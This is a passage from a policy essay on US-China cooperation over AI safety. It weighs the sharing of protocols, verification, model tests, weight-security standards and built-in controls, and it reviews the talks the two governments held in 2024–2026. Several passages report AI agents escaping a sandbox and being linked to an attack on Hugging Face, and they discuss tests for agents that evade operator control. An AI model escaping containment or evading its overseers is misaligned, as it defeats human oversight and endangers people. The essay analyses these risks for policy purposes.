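Protocols rank as the safest to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification ranks nearly as safe because inspectors can limit themselves to checking claims that both sides have already made. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory, worked this way by allowing only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Evaluations are riskier because good tests include techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and testing whether a model can help with biological weapons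 requires expert knowledge of those weapons. Shared computers are riskier still because a rival can use them for other purposes.

The paper recommends starting with protocols and verification, without ruling out the other two. Its ratings are preliminary judgements by researchers at Western institutions, and they cover only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits, which matter just as much. Sharing a protocol that contains only what both sides know carries little risk of revealing secrets, but it also teaches the rival little. It could still do some good, because a company may know about a good practice for years without adopting it, just as the United States was slow to install coded locks on its nuclear weapons.

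The verification methods governments would most want hardly exist yet. Checking how much computing a rival uses may require a device on its chips, and two countries that design one together may have to reveal how their hardware works. A rival could also build a flaw into the device that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws, which would make it harder to keep a flaw hidden.

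They also think rivals could compare ways of testing the systems that monitor and contain an AI model, with less spillover than comparing tests of the model itself. This is one of their less prominent suggestions, but it looks better after the accidents of 2026. A method for finding holes in a sandbox like the one OpenAI's agents escaped would help a Chinese developer keep its agents in, and it would do little to make them better at writing software or designing drugs. Rivals would still need to share the method with some care, because it could help somebody train agents to escape.

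### Whether to bring in the engineers

In January 2025, RAND advised the United States to keep its talks with China mostly away from technical matters. Officials could discuss how companies should manage risk, which model abilities should cause alarm, how to run a government safety institute, and how to report accidents. The United States might also learn from the talks, since all three of China's regulations on AI systems at the time required some form of incident reporting. Such talks can still encourage a rival to use AI more boldly, but they are unlikely to reveal the most sensitive technical details.

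RAND accepts that China's researchers are good enough to discover most American techniques for themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be valuable, particularly if AI progress speeds up. This argument is persuasive for a technique that makes models much more powerful, but less so for a way of keeping agents inside a sandbox, because Americans gain nothing if a Chinese developer takes three months longer to work that out.

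Sheehan wants to include technical exchange from the start. Under "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the dangers of its own systems because it thinks doing so is in its own interest, whatever the other does. Binding agreements would be a bonus. The two governments would meet to warn each other about new threats and share ways of detecting dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading a human operator's control. If discussing a particular test seemed too risky, officials could talk about testing in more general terms.

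That fallback is close to what RAND recommends, so the disagreement is mainly about where to begin. It depends on whether specialists can explain how to test for an ability without explaining how to build it. Sheehan concedes that the line is sometimes fine. It probably varies by test. The two explanations are hard to separate for a hacking test, but much easier to separate for a test of whether a monitor raises the alarm when an agent opens a forbidden connection.

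RAND also supports early contact because it may make technical cooperation possible later. It says the sharing of coded locks succeeded because American and Soviet experts had already been in contact. This explanation fits Ding's account of the Russian laboratories in the 1990s better than it fits the 1960s, when a magazine article and a speech were enough. If the same holds for AI, rivals could share simple ideas immediately and would need years of meetings only for complicated ones.

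The talks would also show each government how seriously the other takes the dangers. Sheehan does not expect trust, but he thinks officials who ask detailed questions can tell whether their counterparts have really worked on a problem, even if they cannot tell whether they will act. This is plausible, and it could correct each side's assumption that the other has abandoned safety to win. But the talks would need specialists on both sides, and even then they could learn only so much. General Kidwai could describe Pakistan's nuclear controls in impressive detail, and the Americans who had paid for some of the equipment still did not know how well it worked.

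Sheehan also warns against letting China trade safety measures for access to American chips. A developer that tests its models only as a concession will probably test them badly. The nuclear cases lend this some support, since Russian managers who had accepted alarms mainly because they were free often lost interest in maintaining them. Ukraine is a counterexample because it gave up its warheads as part of a bargain, but the warheads needed no further effort from Ukraine once they were gone, whereas a developer has to test every new model.

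### Three offers to a rival

If the American government wanted to make Chinese AI safer, it could publish a standard for guarding model weights, explain a method for testing models, or supply a control to be built into a Chinese developer's computing system. The argument for helping a rival has the same four premises as before: a failure in China endangers Americans, the Americans know a remedy, sharing it does them less harm than it prevents, and the Chinese will accept and use it.

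The standard might require approval from two people for every copy of the weights, a limit on how fast data can leave the network, and encryption with the keys on a separate device. Each country could write its own software to meet the standard. Countries already share international standards for encryption devices in this way. Bucknall and colleagues think the same could work for model weights, perhaps with outside inspectors who check the protection without seeing the weights.

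Chinese developers that keep their models secret would gain from the standard, as would anyone whom a criminal might attack with a stolen model. A developer that publishes its weights would gain nothing. Thieves would learn which barriers to expect but would not get the keys. The United States might lose a little of its own ability to spy, though a standard that stops criminals would not stop a major intelligence service. A Chinese engineer could read the standard without meeting an American or admitting to a weakness, just as a Soviet engineer could read the Pentagon's article in 1961. The doubtful premise is that companies would use the standard. A company may ignore it if it slows down researchers, and the US government would have no way of knowing.

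A testing method would protect more people than a standard for guarding weights, because it could reveal a danger in a model before the developer publishes it, after which guarding the weights can't help. The Americans could share only what they test for, add how they run the test, or also include the exact tasks and the tricks that raise the score. Each addition would make the Chinese result more reliable but reveal more. The Americans might share only what they test for in hacking and biology, but they could probably share more about testing containment.

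Two laboratories would need some contact to use a testing method well. If a Chinese team found that its model completed 12 tasks out of 100 and an American team had expected about 40, they would have to work out whether the model was weaker or the team had run the test badly. Much of the skill this takes is tacit knowledge, which is hard to pass on in writing. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure computing environments that keep test questions private, so one side might be able to run the other's test without seeing them. Chinese developers would have good reason to accept a test they could run alone on their own machines. They or their government would decide whether to delay a profitable model after a bad result.

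The built-in control could be a device that holds the keys to a model and cuts an agent's internet connection unless two people approve the connection. It would protect more reliably than the other two offers because it would work even if the staff were careless. But China would almost certainly refuse it. A device that can cut a connection on a Chinese supervisor's order might also cut it on an American's, and Chinese engineers would find it as hard to rule out a hidden switch as Pakistani engineers would have. The Americans would also need to know how the Chinese system works to design the device. If they used a similar device at home, Chinese engineers could take their own apart to look for ways to defeat the American version.

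American and Russian engineers needed years of regular contact before they could test each other's warhead monitors, even though the monitors stayed outside the warhead. American and Chinese AI developers have no comparable contact. Publishing the design of the control and letting China build its own would be a better offer.

| Offer | Who gains most | What leaks | Trust needed between engineers |
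|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard for guarding weights | Developers with secret models, and possible victims of thieves | The kinds of barrier to expect | None |
| Method for testing models | Anyone a dangerous model could harm, in any country | Little from a general description; much more from tasks and tricks | Some, to run the test well and interpret it |
| Control built into the rival's system | The rival, if the control is honest | How each side's systems work | Years of regular contact, and perhaps more than that |

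### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese researchers have long worked together on AI, more than researchers from any other two countries. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers, although Americans wrote most such papers without any foreign partner. The two governments started later. Their presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks dedicated to it.

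In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that they also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but the headline of the Reuters report they cite mentions only human control of nuclear arms. Avoiding integration would be a much larger promise, since it could also cover the software that warns a president of an attack.

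Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific plan, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Although this was only a remark in a television interview, it is the closest that any of the talks have come to nuclear security help, because the protocol would guard something dangerous against thieves whom both governments fear.

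At their next meeting, in Washington in late September, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also issued a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the planned talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the dialogue would meet by November.

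Bessent gave the fullest American account of these plans on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. He said the governments "expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. A direct channel would let either side alert the other to serious incidents. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, carries much the same quotations in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The expected exchange is weaker than an agreement, but it would cover testing practices, which Sheehan had wanted the governments to discuss.

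Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. American officials claimed more the next day. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. Trump told journalists that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. He did not explain what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

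It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, called it the "next exchange", which suggests that officials had already held one. Talks before Xi's September visit were planned, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). But on 10 November Bessent described the exchange of testing practices as still to come. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but that is different from specialists comparing tests. The record on trade is clearer. China's Commerce Ministry announced that a new Board of Trade had first met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

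| Step | How firm it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Agreement between presidents | Promises restraint |
| AI dialogue, May and September 2026 | Agreement between presidents, announced by governments | Informs |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | The same | Informs, after something has gone wrong |
| Keeping models from non-state actors, May 2026 | Bessent's remark | Would secure models if the governments set it up |
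| Exchange of testing practices, November 2026 | Expectation in Bessent's prepared speech | Informs, and could lead to safer models |
| Humans in major military operations, November 2026 | Bessent's remark | Promises restraint |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's remark | Unknown |

None of the steps the governments have agreed on guards a model, fixes a sandbox or stops an employee from misusing anything. The promise about nuclear weapons could make the world safer if both armed forces follow it, but neither president has offered the other a way to check that they do.

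The incident channel is the most practical of these steps, because a government that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate. But Washington can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI took a week to link its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington could not have given Beijing a useful warning during that week, and could have done so afterwards only if OpenAI had promptly told the government. The channel therefore depends on rules requiring companies to monitor their agents and report accidents.

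China and the United States would also need to agree on what counts as an incident, as Bucknall and colleagues recommend. If China reported every escape from a sandbox and the United States reported only escapes that did damage, a month without American reports would be weaker evidence that no escapes had happened than a month without Chinese reports. Officials on each side could easily misread the other's silence.

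### How the talks look from China

Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting list AI as one of many subjects. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the state newspaper Global Times reported Xi as saying that the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. His reported words support the general point in Bessent's remark about military decisions, but they do not mention military operations. Wu Xinbo, who heads an international studies institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the newspaper that working teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice.

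Writers at two Chinese universities have been hopeful. Ten days after the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and said the meeting had moved the subject into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. A summary of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, by Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, called the presidents' discussion of AI constructive. Both universities are close enough to the state that they would be unlikely to criticize a summit Xi had just attended, so their optimism is weak evidence of what Chinese officials privately expect.

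According to Asia Times (2026), other Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI. They expected further American restrictions. Bessent had given the opposite explanation in May, saying that the United States could hold the talks "because we are in the lead". Each side was telling its own public that the other was negotiating from weakness. Russian officials eventually resented being treated as recipients of American aid, and Chinese officials would probably resent it sooner, so any exchange has a better chance if both countries have something to teach. China could share its experience of regulation. Sheehan credits it with the world's most detailed AI rules, including mandatory registration and testing of models.

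The commentators were right about the restrictions. On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. He Weiwen, a researcher at a Chinese think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to deal with the problems it had created. Bessent saw no conflict between the two policies, and in his CNBC interview he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government can limit a rival's access to chips and still send it a safety standard, but Chinese engineers would be even less likely to accept an American device in their computers while Washington was trying to limit how many computers they could use.

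### How allies test models together

Governments that trust one another can run tests together as well as describe them to each other. In 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's model o1 before its deployment. An international network of such institutes also tried out joint testing that year, using software from its British and Singaporean members. Bucknall and colleagues call this collaboration, because the partners do a task together. Sheehan's plan for the United States and China would instead have each country work separately towards a similar goal.

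Joint testing is more informative because two teams that examine the same model can see whether their methods agree. If their results differ, they can compare procedures to find out why. It also requires more trust, since a partner may get privileged access to an unreleased model and to the equipment that tests it. A hostile partner could copy something or leave a back door, although Bucknall and colleagues think such a partner would be unlikely to escape detection completely. Joint testing is closer to the nuclear cooperation between the United States and Britain than to the limited guidance the United States discussed with France.

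A joint test, even among allies, may show that a model helps with hacking, but it does not secure the model. The company still has to fix the fault or hold the model back. Each extra team with access to the weights also gives thieves another place to steal them from, so institutes that test a model together need to protect it as well as its developer does.

The United States and China have cooperated in a more limited way by taking part, with about thirty countries, in an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which published an interim version in May 2024. The report reviewed existing research, so no government had to open a model to a rival. It could establish what scientists already knew about the dangers, but not whether a particular unreleased model in California or Hangzhou posed them.
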